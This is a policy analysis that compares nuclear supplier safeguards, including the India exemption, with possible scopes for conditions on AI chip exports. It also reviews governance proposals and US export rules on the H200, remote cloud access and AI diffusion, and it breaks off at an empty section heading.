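The IAEA's main answer was the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adds it to a full-scope agreement reports not only its stocks of nuclear material but also many activities, including uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of enrichment. The protocol doesn't guarantee that they will find a hidden plant.

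The protocol is voluntary. By May 2023, 135 NPT members without nuclear weapons had ratified one, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), and about 50 had not. Four had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, although the treaty requires one. When Iran stopped applying its protocol and other monitoring measures in February 2021, its comprehensive agreement stayed in force, but the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

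Australia, Canada and New Zealand suggested that suppliers treat the protocol as part of full-scope safeguards and require both, according to the Acronym Institute's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. In 2011 the suppliers agreed to expect a protocol, or a suitable regional arrangement, from buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. But for an ordinary power reactor, the general rule still requires only the full-scope agreement.

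### Fuel for Tarapur and reactors at Chashma

India's power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, tested the safety exception. An American company built its first two reactors, which started up in 1969 under item-specific safeguards. The United States stopped supplying fuel after its 1978 law required full-scope safeguards. France took over in 1982 and stopped in 1993, after adopting the same requirement. China, which was not yet in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then supplied some fuel.

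Russia delivered more fuel in 2001, arguing that the reactors needed it to operate safely. Nearly all the other members of the group objected. Their case looks stronger, because an operator who runs out of fresh fuel can shut the reactor down, after which it needs cooling and maintenance but no new fuel. If "safe operation" includes the fuel for normal operation, the exception covers the most important thing a reactor owner imports. But the group could not stop the sale, and Russia supplied Tarapur again in 2006.

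China's reactor sales at Chashma, in the Pakistani province of Punjab, tested the exemption for existing contracts. China agreed to build the first reactor there in 1991 and the second in 2004, shortly before it joined the group, so these sales were not hard to defend. It later agreed to build a third and a fourth, and claimed that its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered them. American officials disputed this, but the reactors started up in 2016 and 2017. Each is under item-specific safeguards, so China could say it met the older standard.

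Russia used a similar argument for two large reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, tracing the deal to a 1988 Soviet agreement. Stewart finds that other suppliers were already worried about Russian nuclear sales to India in 1994, two years after the Warsaw meeting. In each case the seller decided for itself whether the exception applied, and the other members could do little except complain.

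### The 2008 exemption for India

The group agreed openly to the largest exception, which was for India. In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would seek full civil nuclear cooperation. India would not accept full-scope safeguards, which would have put its weapons material under inspection or forced it to give up its weapons. It offered instead to separate its civil and military facilities and put the civil ones under safeguards.

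In its 2006 separation plan, India listed as civilian 14 of the 22 power reactors it had in operation or under construction. Six of the 14 were foreign-supplied or built with foreign help and would have come under safeguards anyway, while the other eight were Indian-built. India kept the remaining eight power reactors outside safeguards, including two near Madras modelled on Canadian technology, along with its fast breeder reactors, which are well suited to producing plutonium. It agreed to shut down CIRUS, the reactor that had produced the plutonium for its 1974 test. India alone would decide whether any future reactor was civilian or military.

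On 6 September 2008 the suppliers agreed by consensus to exempt India from the full-scope condition. They may sell India specifically nuclear items for use in safeguarded civil facilities. India reaffirmed its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and promised to tighten its export controls. It also promised to accept an additional protocol, though one much narrower than the version for NPT members.

The arrangement falls between the two kinds of condition. Item-specific safeguards would ordinarily have covered 6 of the 22 reactors, and full-scope safeguards would have covered all 22 and everything else. India accepted coverage of 14, including eight that no foreign supplier had built, to gain access to foreign fuel and technology. The offer of supply extended safeguards to domestic equipment, but only to equipment that India was willing to open to inspection.

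Critics argued that the deal would help India's weapons programme through substitution. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors use 350, leaving 50 tonnes for weapons. If it then imports 200 tonnes for the power reactors, it has 250 tonnes of its own uranium to use as it likes, and inspectors will find no breach. India was short of uranium at the time, so the concern was realistic. Whether India would use the extra uranium for weapons depended on how many weapons it wanted and how fast its military reactors could use the fuel.

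Supporters replied that the full-scope condition had not worked on India. Sixteen years after Warsaw, India still had nuclear weapons and was still building its own reactors, and none of its eight newly listed reactors had been open to inspectors. They were right that supplier pressure has limits. But inspections at those eight reactors do little to constrain a country that can make plutonium elsewhere, so the deal's benefits were mostly in energy and diplomacy. The deal also weakened the reward for joining the NPT, because India gained access to nuclear trade without the promises other buyers had made.

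The exemption also bears on the old dispute about Article III.2. If the treaty itself required full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, the group could not have waived them, and any NPT member that sold India reactor fuel would be breaking the treaty. The members who approved the exemption must have thought the full-scope rule was their own policy, which they could change by consensus.

India has since tried to join the group, and NTI reports that China led the opposition in 2016 and 2017. In January 2019 China said India would first have to sign the NPT. Pakistan has also applied to join. It has no exemption like India's, but work began on a fifth Chinese-designed reactor at Chashma in December 2024.

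## Six scopes a condition on AI chips could have

India opened eight domestically built reactors to inspectors in exchange for foreign fuel and technology, but kept its weapons plants closed. A chip supplier could also set a condition that covers more than its own exports but less than the whole importing country. It has at least six options, which are easier to compare using an invented example.

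A company buys 10,000 licensed H200s, which have about the compute of 10,000 H100s. It installs them in a data centre that also holds Huawei chips equivalent to 20,000 H100s. The company has Huawei chips equivalent to another 60,000 H100s at other sites in the country and rents Nvidia chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s in Malaysia. Other companies in the country own older Nvidia chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s and domestic chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s. Half of the domestic chips at every site come from factories that use American equipment.

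| Scope | What the condition binds | Compute covered in the example (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Each exported chip, wherever it is and whoever holds it | 10,000 |
| Model | Every model trained wholly or partly on an exported chip, including copies and modified versions | No fixed amount |
| Data centre | Every AI chip in a data centre that houses an exported chip, whatever its make | 30,000 |
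| Company | All AI compute that the buyer and its affiliates own, rent or otherwise control, in any country | 100,000 |
| Technology | Every AI chip in the recipient state, or used by its companies, that comes from the supplier's designs, software or equipment | 260,000 |
| Full scope | All AI development in the recipient state or under its jurisdiction, whatever chips it uses | 400,000 |

The technology figure is the sum of the 120,000 in Nvidia chips and half of the 280,000 in domestic chips. The model scope has no figure because it applies to files, which can run on any number of chips.

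Conditions with the chip or model scope are item-specific. The data-centre, company and technology scopes also cover some domestic chips, but only those that share a building or an owner with an exported chip, or come from a factory that uses the supplier's technology. Only the last scope is full-scope, because it covers domestic chips whether or not they have such a link to the supplier. A rule on all of one company's compute is not full-scope, since the company's competitors could do the same work without any restriction.

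Most of these scopes have a nuclear counterpart. The exported chip corresponds to a supplied reactor, and the model to the plutonium the reactor makes. The data-centre scope resembles the British "contamination" idea of 1975, and the technology scope the 1978 clause on copies of transferred plants. The company scope has no counterpart, because governments make nuclear safeguards agreements, whereas chip exporters mostly sell to companies.

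A condition's scope affects who has to agree to it. A company can promise to let inspectors see its own chips, including the domestic ones, but not its competitors' chips. For a full-scope condition, the supplier therefore needs a commitment from the recipient's government, or at least laws it trusts that government to enforce.

The model scope also differs from an export control on models, because it applies to a model that the recipient trained itself on chips it bought, not to models that the supplier's own companies want to send abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how US export controls spread from chips to the weights of the most advanced closed models, and later to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in particular.

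### How the scopes overlap

The chip scope is the smallest, and as long as the buyer keeps the H200s in the country, the data-centre, company, technology and full scopes all include them. The scopes in the middle do not always contain one another, because a data centre may house several companies' chips and a company may have several data centres. In the example, the technology scope covers 60,000 of the company's 100,000 H100-equivalents, along with 200,000 that belong to other companies. A supplier that moved from the company scope to the technology scope would therefore add 200,000 H100-equivalents to the condition's coverage and remove 40,000.

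The model scope covers any model trained on the exported chips, whatever hardware it later runs on. If the company trains a model on its H200s and sells copies to every bank in the country, the condition still applies when the banks run those copies on domestic chips. But it doesn't apply to a second model that the company trains on Huawei chips, even if the second model is more dangerous.

Full scope covers almost everything the other scopes do, but chips and model weights can leave the country. If the company resells its H200s to a buyer abroad, or sends a model's weights there, the original recipient's government may no longer have any authority over them. A supplier with a full-scope condition would still want separate terms on resale, as nuclear suppliers do.

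The recipient can also avoid some scopes legally. It could put its H200s in a separate building, so that the data-centre scope covers no domestic chips. It could transfer its Huawei chips to a firm that it does not formally control, which would take them out of the company scope unless the supplier defines "affiliate" broadly. The technology scope gives factories an incentive to replace American equipment. None of these steps would work against a full-scope condition, so the recipient would have to hide the activity, negotiate an exception or refuse the terms.

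### Chips and models of mixed origin

Suppose the company trains a single model on both the H200s and the Huawei chips beside them. This would be awkward because the two brands use different software, but it is possible. The chip scope covers only the part of the work done on the H200s, so it is not much use to a supplier worried about the finished model.

Under the model scope, the supplier has to decide how much its chips must contribute to a model before the condition applies. The nuclear rules on mixed fuel put safeguards on all of a reactor's plutonium if the supplied share was at least 30%, and on a proportional share of the plutonium if it was lower. In the example, the H200s do a third of the computing, so a similar rule would cover the whole model. If the company used only 4,000 of them, their share would fall to a sixth. Inspectors can set aside a sixth of a batch of plutonium,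 but a model's weights only work together, so the rule has to cover either the whole model or none of it.

A 30% threshold would give the company a reason to stop at 29%. It seems better to cover any model that an exported chip helped to train, since even a small share may have made the training possible. But the company could then use its H200s only for running models and train only on domestic chips. The model scope would then cover nothing, even though the H200s had freed the domestic chips for training.

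The data-centre scope covers the mixed cluster without any calculation, but it needs a definition of a data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has one that a supplier could adapt. The paper's authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their definition treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or the chips are networked to work on the same task. Two buildings joined by a fast cable would then count as one site, so moving the H200s to a neighbouring building would not be enough to separate them from the other chips.

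Companies often train a model in stages and may use different chips for different stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of data. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained model, usually with far less compute. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. If a company pretrained a model of that size on Huawei chips and fine-tuned it with 10²³ operations on H200s, the imported chips would perform about 3% of the computation. The model scope as defined here would cover the resulting model, but a 30% threshold would not, even though fine-tuning may add the skill that the supplier fears.

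Even then, the condition covers only the fine-tuned model, because the original has never been on an exported chip. The company could use what it learned to repeat the fine-tuning on domestic chips and get a similar model with no conditions. If the company instead pretrains on the H200s and fine-tunes on Huawei chips, the condition covers every later version, because they all descend from weights it already covers. The model scope therefore covers more when the company uses exported chips early in a model's development.

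It is harder to say how a condition should treat distillation, in which a company trains a domestic model on the outputs of a covered one. The company might have the covered model answer millions of questions, then use the answers to train a new model on Huawei chips. The model scope does not include the new weights because they are neither a copy nor a modified version of the old ones.

The nuclear rules would suggest including models trained on another model's answers, since safeguards follow plutonium through each later round of fuel. But unlike plutonium, those answers can be posted online, where other developers may train on them without knowing it. A rule that covered every such model would soon have no clear limit.

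A supplier could restrict the rule to developers who deliberately train on a covered model's outputs in bulk, but it would then have to prove the developers' intent. It could also borrow the presumption from the 1978 technology clause and treat every model that a company trains within, say, two years of its first covered model as derived from that model. That would make the model scope almost as broad as the company scope, and it would still miss a different company that had collected the covered model's outputs. Under a full-scope condition, nobody has to determine whether a new model derives from a covered one.

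### Rented compute and military data centres

The chips that the company rents in Malaysia never enter its home country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US chip controls assume suppliers can keep restricted users away from equivalent cloud services, but the controls themselves provide no way to do this. Separate conditions may apply to the Malaysian data centre. But the conditions on the company's own H200s cover the rented chips only if they extend to compute that the company uses without owning, which is why the definition of the company scope includes renting.

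A full-scope condition could also miss these chips if it applied only to the recipient's territory. The standard safeguards agreement for NPT members avoids this by covering nuclear material on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI, making each government responsible for training by any entity within its jurisdiction. If a company in one country employed someone in a second to operate chips in a third, their rules on banned research would require each government to stop the part under its authority. A supplier would need similar wording to prevent a company from meeting a full-scope condition at home while doing its most sensitive training abroad.

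Suppose the recipient's army builds a data centre with Huawei chips and trains its own models there. The army has bought nothing from the supplier, so the chip, data-centre and company scopes do not apply. The technology scope covers any of the chips made in factories that use American equipment. Full scope covers the whole site, unless the two governments agree to exempt it.

Comprehensive nuclear safeguards apply only to peaceful activities, and AI laws often have a similar limit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that many of the legal frameworks it covers exclude defence and national security, most clearly the EU's AI Act. Governments often don't publish their separate rules for military AI. If a supplier accepted a recipient country's ordinary AI law as proof that the country met a full-scope condition, the condition would probably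 not cover the army's data centre in practice.

Such an exemption would weaken an AI agreement more than the submarine exception weakens the NPT. The submarine exception is narrow because only countries that have renounced nuclear weapons can use it. No comparable promise exists for military AI, and the exempt data centre could be the largest in the country. The MIRI draft has no general military exemption. It allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though it concedes that other countries may find this special treatment unfair.

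### What a full-scope rule would count

"All AI development" is too vague for a supplier to enforce, so a full-scope rule has to count something more definite: chips, training runs, models or research.

The most obvious scope is the chips themselves. An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which each state tells an international body how many cutting-edge AI chips it has, where they are and what they can do. Every chip has a unique identifier, and the state also reports the machines that make such chips. Inspectors look for large numbers of chips at undeclared sites. Under an export condition with this scope, the supplier would learn how much the recipient could train, but not what it was training.

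A chip count also needs a lower limit. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and so rarely belong to one person. They work out what someone could do with a cluster that small. On 8-bit numbers an H100 performs nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps half of that is useful:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

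At this rate, the owner would need about a week for a training run of 10²² operations and two years for one of 10²⁴. But according to an estimate cited in the paper, better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a model that would once have taken two years to train would take the same 16 chips about 27 days. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

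If the rule applies to training runs instead, the government can ban a run or require approval before it starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes rules for runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At 16-bit precision and half of full speed, the company in the example would need nearly eight months for such a run on its 10,000 H200s, but about a month on its 80,000 H100-equivalents in Huawei chips. A rule on training runs would apply equally to both, whereas a condition on the H200s wouldn't cover the run on Huawei chips.

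The threshold depends on the rule's purpose. Belfield wants his threshold to rise over time, so that it affects only the few largest systems. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Belfield's figure, and says this limit may have to fall as methods improve.

A rule on training runs does not cover what a recipient does with models it already has. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many. Running thousands of copies of a capable model may also be dangerous, even if nobody trains a new one. The MIRI paper acknowledges that governments would also need to control the running of models if an existing one could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research.

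A rule could also count models and regulate them by what they can do. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) takes roughly this approach. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities before release, and models without such abilities would be left to national policy. A model's abilities are closest to what a supplier cares about, and a rule based on them would catch a dangerous model however little compute it took. But a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. By then someone may have stolen the weights, or the developer may be using the model in secret. Because of this uncertainty, Belfield and the MIRI paper both use compute as a substitute for ability.

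A condition that covers research has the broadest scope. The MIRI draft restricts work on better training methods, on training across scattered sites and on kinds of AI beyond machine learning. It also restricts work on better AI chip designs and manufacturing methods, which would stop a recipient from improving its domestic chips. These restrictions address the falling cost of training, which the other three kinds of rule do not. They are also the hardest to check, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this work. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, but that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

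A supplier that wants to prevent dangerous training would probably have to count both chips and training runs. The chip accounts show where a large run could take place, and the rule on runs defines what the recipient may not do there. Restrictions on research are much more demanding for the recipient, and few governments would accept them just to buy chips.

### Four proposals that link chips to national rules

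Several authors have proposed that countries should get advanced chips only if they regulate AI at home. No government has adopted any of these plans, which differ in how much they would require of the recipient country.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, calls his version the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A recipient would have to bring its own rules into line with those safeguards and keep track of its advanced chips. Under the rules he has in mind, companies would notify the government before a very large training run, report large data centres, protect model weights from theft and share the results of safety tests. A state that failed to comply would lose access to new chips until it did. He expects losing access to matter because older chips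 soon fall behind.

Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the NPT, which he describes as barring exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Most suppliers read that article more narrowly, so his proposal is closer to the policy they adopted in 1992. Under both, the recipient has to meet a national standard before it can buy.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries, as international bodies already check national rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. A careful company in a country with lax rules could not get a certificate of its own, because the organisation would certify only jurisdictions. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by three of the same authors, explains that a country could fail because its regulations were too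 weak or because it did not enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and might also have to refuse to sell chips to those countries.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, a country joins by committing to regulate the most advanced AI developed or deployed in its jurisdiction, help spread the benefits of AI, and work with other members to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members. An international organisation would set the safety standards and could carry out inspections, but each government would write and enforce its own laws. A country that broke the terms could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. In return for accepting the terms, poorer members might receive cash or cheap access to AI models or computing capacity. O'Keefe warns that a country might take shared chips or weights and then leave, so members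 would have to design the benefits to account for that risk.

The MIRI draft demands far more. Besides the ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations, a member would have to:

- report every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site;
- move all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days, and accept continuous monitoring there;
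- update its register of those clusters at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and wait for approval;
- accept monitoring of its chip factories, and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor.

Members of the treaty would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members, so access to these goods is one incentive to join. The treaty's main aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

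### Domestic chips under the four proposals

The MIRI draft is the only one of the four that clearly covers domestic chips. It defines a cluster by its computing capacity, regardless of where the chips came from, and its examples include CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei builds from its own chips. Its rules on factories also cover chips that haven't been sold yet. If China joined, Huawei's production would be monitored in the same way as production for Nvidia.

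Belfield would apply safeguards to AI development in the whole country, which implies that they would cover a training run on domestic chips. He does not say so when he sets out the agreement, and in some of the details he assumes that domestic chips will not matter much. At a minimum, his chip registry would rely on reports from Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, so a chip designed by Huawei and made in a Chinese factory would not appear in it. He also expects members to require security features on the latest chips because all production takes place in their territory, and he thinks domestic supply chains elsewhere are years or decades away.

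O'Keefe's safety rules also apply to any advanced AI in a member's jurisdiction, regardless of the chips used. He doesn't say whether members would have to declare chips they make themselves. A country that can make enough good chips has little to lose from expulsion, and O'Keefe writes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China became a member.

Certification of a country's regulations should also cover domestic chips, if the standards apply to all AI development. The summary by Trager and colleagues mentions chips only as something members could refuse to export. Their ban on imports matters more here, because it lets members press a country that no longer needs foreign chips but still wants to sell its goods abroad. The ban would be hard to apply, though, because almost any manufacturer may use AI somewhere in design or production, and customs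 officers can't see that in the finished product.

### What suppliers would accept themselves

In 1992 several nuclear suppliers asked buyers to meet a standard that the suppliers themselves did not meet. All four AI proposals would bind suppliers to some extent. O'Keefe puts domestic regulation first among the members' commitments, and the United States and its allies would have to make that commitment too. He worries that they might be lenient with their leading companies, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI they develop themselves.

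Under the certification plan, founding states would agree on common standards that their own regulations must meet. But Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need separate rules. A supplier state could therefore hold a certificate while its armed forces trained models of any size.

Members of Belfield's agency would have to follow the same safeguards as the countries they sell to. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, so the suppliers would write the standards for others. He expects critics to object, as they do to the NPT, that the agreement divides countries into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The comparison is not quite fair, since any country that meets the safeguards could buy the chips, but the states that control the supply would still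 set the safeguards.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would accept the same limits on training as everyone else, along with monitoring of their own chips and factories. But they would also be the first two members of the council that runs the agreement, each with a veto, and their inspectors would approve or refuse other countries' training runs. The council would have to agree unanimously before inspectors could enter a suspected secret site, so either country could block such an inspection on its own territory.

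## How far current export rules reach

The United States has not adopted any of these proposals, and none of its export rules sets a full-scope condition. Several rules do reach beyond the exported chip, in one of two ways. A rule can restrict other chips by requiring permission to make, sell or use them. Or it can only count them, for instance by basing a buyer's allowance of Nvidia chips on how many Huawei chips the buyer has, without restricting how the buyer uses the Huawei chips.

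A 2018 law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but only of "items subject to U.S. jurisdiction", according to the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the legal text of the H200 rule. A Chinese chip made without American technology falls outside that power. BIS could influence how such a chip is used only indirectly, by refusing to license American chips to a buyer that rejected terms on the rest of its equipment, and no published rule does this today.

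### H200s for China

The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of 20,919 for AMD's MI325X, which only just qualifies, and about 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200, which is far over the limit. The chips must also ship from the United States to a user in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in a third country, BIS will normally refuse.

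BIS caps each product's sales to China at half of its American sales, measured in TPP from the product's first shipments to American customers. If those customers have received a million H200s, Chinese buyers can have up to 500,000, and AMD's chip has its own allowance. The calculation counts chips sold in the United States but not chips made by Chinese companies, so the allowance would stay the same if Huawei doubled its production. One stated aim of the conditions is to keep the destination country's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply, but a cap on imports of one product cannot ensure that in a country with its own chip industry.

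The screening terms cover who uses the imported chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons work, and that no barred party will get remote access to them. It must also list the cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and several other places who will use the chips. Huawei is on the US trade blacklist, so it cannot be a party to the sale or use the chips remotely. But the rule does not stop the buyer from installing Huawei's chips alongside the imported ones.

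Before export, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale checks that the chips perform as the exporter described. It may test a sample from each batch. The tests show whether a chip is faster than Nvidia declared, but not what the buyer does with it.

One term covers models as well as chips. If the buyer rents out H200s as a cloud service, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on those chips to a user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its customers also may not give barred parties remote access to a model trained on the chips. A cloud customer that published its weights online, as DeepSeek has done with its models, would seem to break the condition on transfers, because anyone could download them.

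This is a narrow version of the model scope. It applies only where a cloud service is involved, so a company that trains on its own H200s makes no such promise. The rule also sets no minimum share of the training that the H200s must perform, so it is unclear whether it covers a model trained partly on Huawei chips. The term controls who gets the weights but doesn't restrict how the developer trains or tests the model.

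Foreign chips also affect American licensing because a related section of the regulations provides for case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function as a controlled American one. A good Chinese chip may therefore make it easier to get a licence to export an American chip, though that licence puts no terms on the Chinese chip.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

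Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently still rent them in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which took effect while the public could still comment. One of the rule's aims is to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models.

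The new section 744.24 of the US export rules requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

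It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, but only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The company in the earlier example, which rents the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, uses about 158 million TPP, or 13 times the threshold, so its provider would need a licence.

The restriction also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, or supplies it with one, the data centre counts as providing compute to the Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those used by online shops, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

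The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information and the supplier can't resolve the doubt before shipping, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

The duties also continue after the sale. Suppose a data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. BIS treats the new use as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved, and their holder then needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that operators already serving such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, not just apply for one. The law firm adds that this provision applies to a "significant volume" of compute without defining the term.

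The rule looks at the customer's parent company but doesn't limit the customer's total compute. The threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of "linked" data centres. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) quotes the definition of linked data centres as ones that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators and have 14,000 in all, with no operator above the threshold. It is also unclear whether one operator must add up the compute it provides to separate Chinese customers. Two customers with 500 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if their compute were counted together.

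BIS could still act in some of these cases by notifying a supplier that a particular shipment needs a licence. It also relies on a 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" based in a restricted country. BIS now interprets this phrase to include a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute, and maintains that the control always had this meaning. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS has advised companies in breach to report themselves.

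Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. In principle, a Chinese company could rent the same chips in the United States that it needs permission to use in Malaysia.

BIS may also have gone further than the law allows. It used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity itself, and it supported a bill that would give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). If BIS's power over the use of American chips abroad is in doubt, its legal basis for directly regulating chips with no American connection would be weaker still.

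### Chinese chips and the 12 million threshold

Suppose the Malaysian operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s, along with Huawei chips of the same total processing power. The H100s alone come to about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold. Adding the Huawei chips brings the total to about 15.8 million, so whether the operator needs a licence may depend on whether those chips count.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer paraphrases aggregate TPP as the sum for "the specified ICs or commodities in the relevant group", where ICs are chips. WilmerHale describes it as the sum of all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. Neither paraphrase makes clear whether chips made without American technology count. The export code for advanced chips, 3A090, describes them by performance, which is a reason to count any chip that is fast enough, but the regulations govern only items under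 US jurisdiction, which is a reason to leave these chips out. An operator that has them alongside US-controlled chips at one site would be wise to ask BIS.

On the broader reading, foreign chips could push a site over the threshold, but the licence would still be for the American ones. A data centre with only chips outside US jurisdiction needs no licence under section 744.24, however large it is. Huawei's Ascend chips may count on either reading, because BIS presumes that American technology went into them.

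The 50% test in the older control raises a similar question. If a Chinese company uses 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, its share is 60%. Suppose the operator then adds Huawei chips equivalent to 400 H100s for other customers. If those chips count towards the centre's total compute, the Chinese company's share falls to 43% and it is no longer the main user, so counting foreign chips would weaken the control in this case.

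The rule is clearer about American chips in foreign-made equipment. US regulations normally exempt a foreign product if only a small part of its value comes from controlled American components. Under section 744.24, a seller that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on this exemption. A foreign-made server is therefore still covered if it contains Nvidia chips, but the rule does not cover everything else in the building.

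### Licences by country

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to barred users. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination and the companies involved, according to the National Law Review.

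BIS decides each application partly on how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The rule also includes a warning that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. These terms resemble a full-scope condition in that they apply to the recipient state as well as the buyer, but they concern what happens to American chips. Malaysia could satisfy BIS without any law on how its companies train AI, and it would gain nothing by regulating training on Chinese chips.

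BIS issued a separate rule for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. The terms have since changed, and shipments there now need a licence unless every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list, as Holland & Knight explain. This approval depends on the companies, not on the Emirates' rules for AI developers.

Press reports in March 2026 described a more ambitious draft that would have made the largest exports depend on security assurances from the buyer's government or investment in American data centres. The draft never became a rule. Its terms would have involved governments directly, but their assurances would have covered only the security of American chips, not domestic ones.

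### Company-wide shares in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration came closer to a company-wide condition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule offered trusted companies from the United States and allied countries a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their advanced computing power in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States.

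The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, measured a company's computing power by adding up the TPP of all chips that belong to the company, its parents or its subsidiaries and "meet or exceed the scope" of the code for data-centre chips. The wording does not mention who made the chips, so it seems to have included fast chips from any country.

The rule would have restricted where a company installed even chips that no American firm had sold it. Suppose a British company had American chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. It could have put up to 25,000 outside the allied group, including at most 7,000 in India. If it then bought non-American chips equivalent to another 20,000 H100s and installed them in Britain, its total would have risen to 120,000 and its allowance outside the group to 30,000. Installing the new chips in India instead would have put it over the 7% limit.

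This condition applied to the whole company, but it controlled only where the compute was located. The company could have trained any model in an approved country. The rule also capped chip sales to each country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Those caps limited licensed imports and did not count chips that the country made itself.

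The Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models and extended US jurisdiction over them worldwide. None of this was enforced. Companies had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May 2025, but two days before that deadline BIS announced that it would drop the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed both the company shares and the control on weights.

### Foreign chips made with American technology

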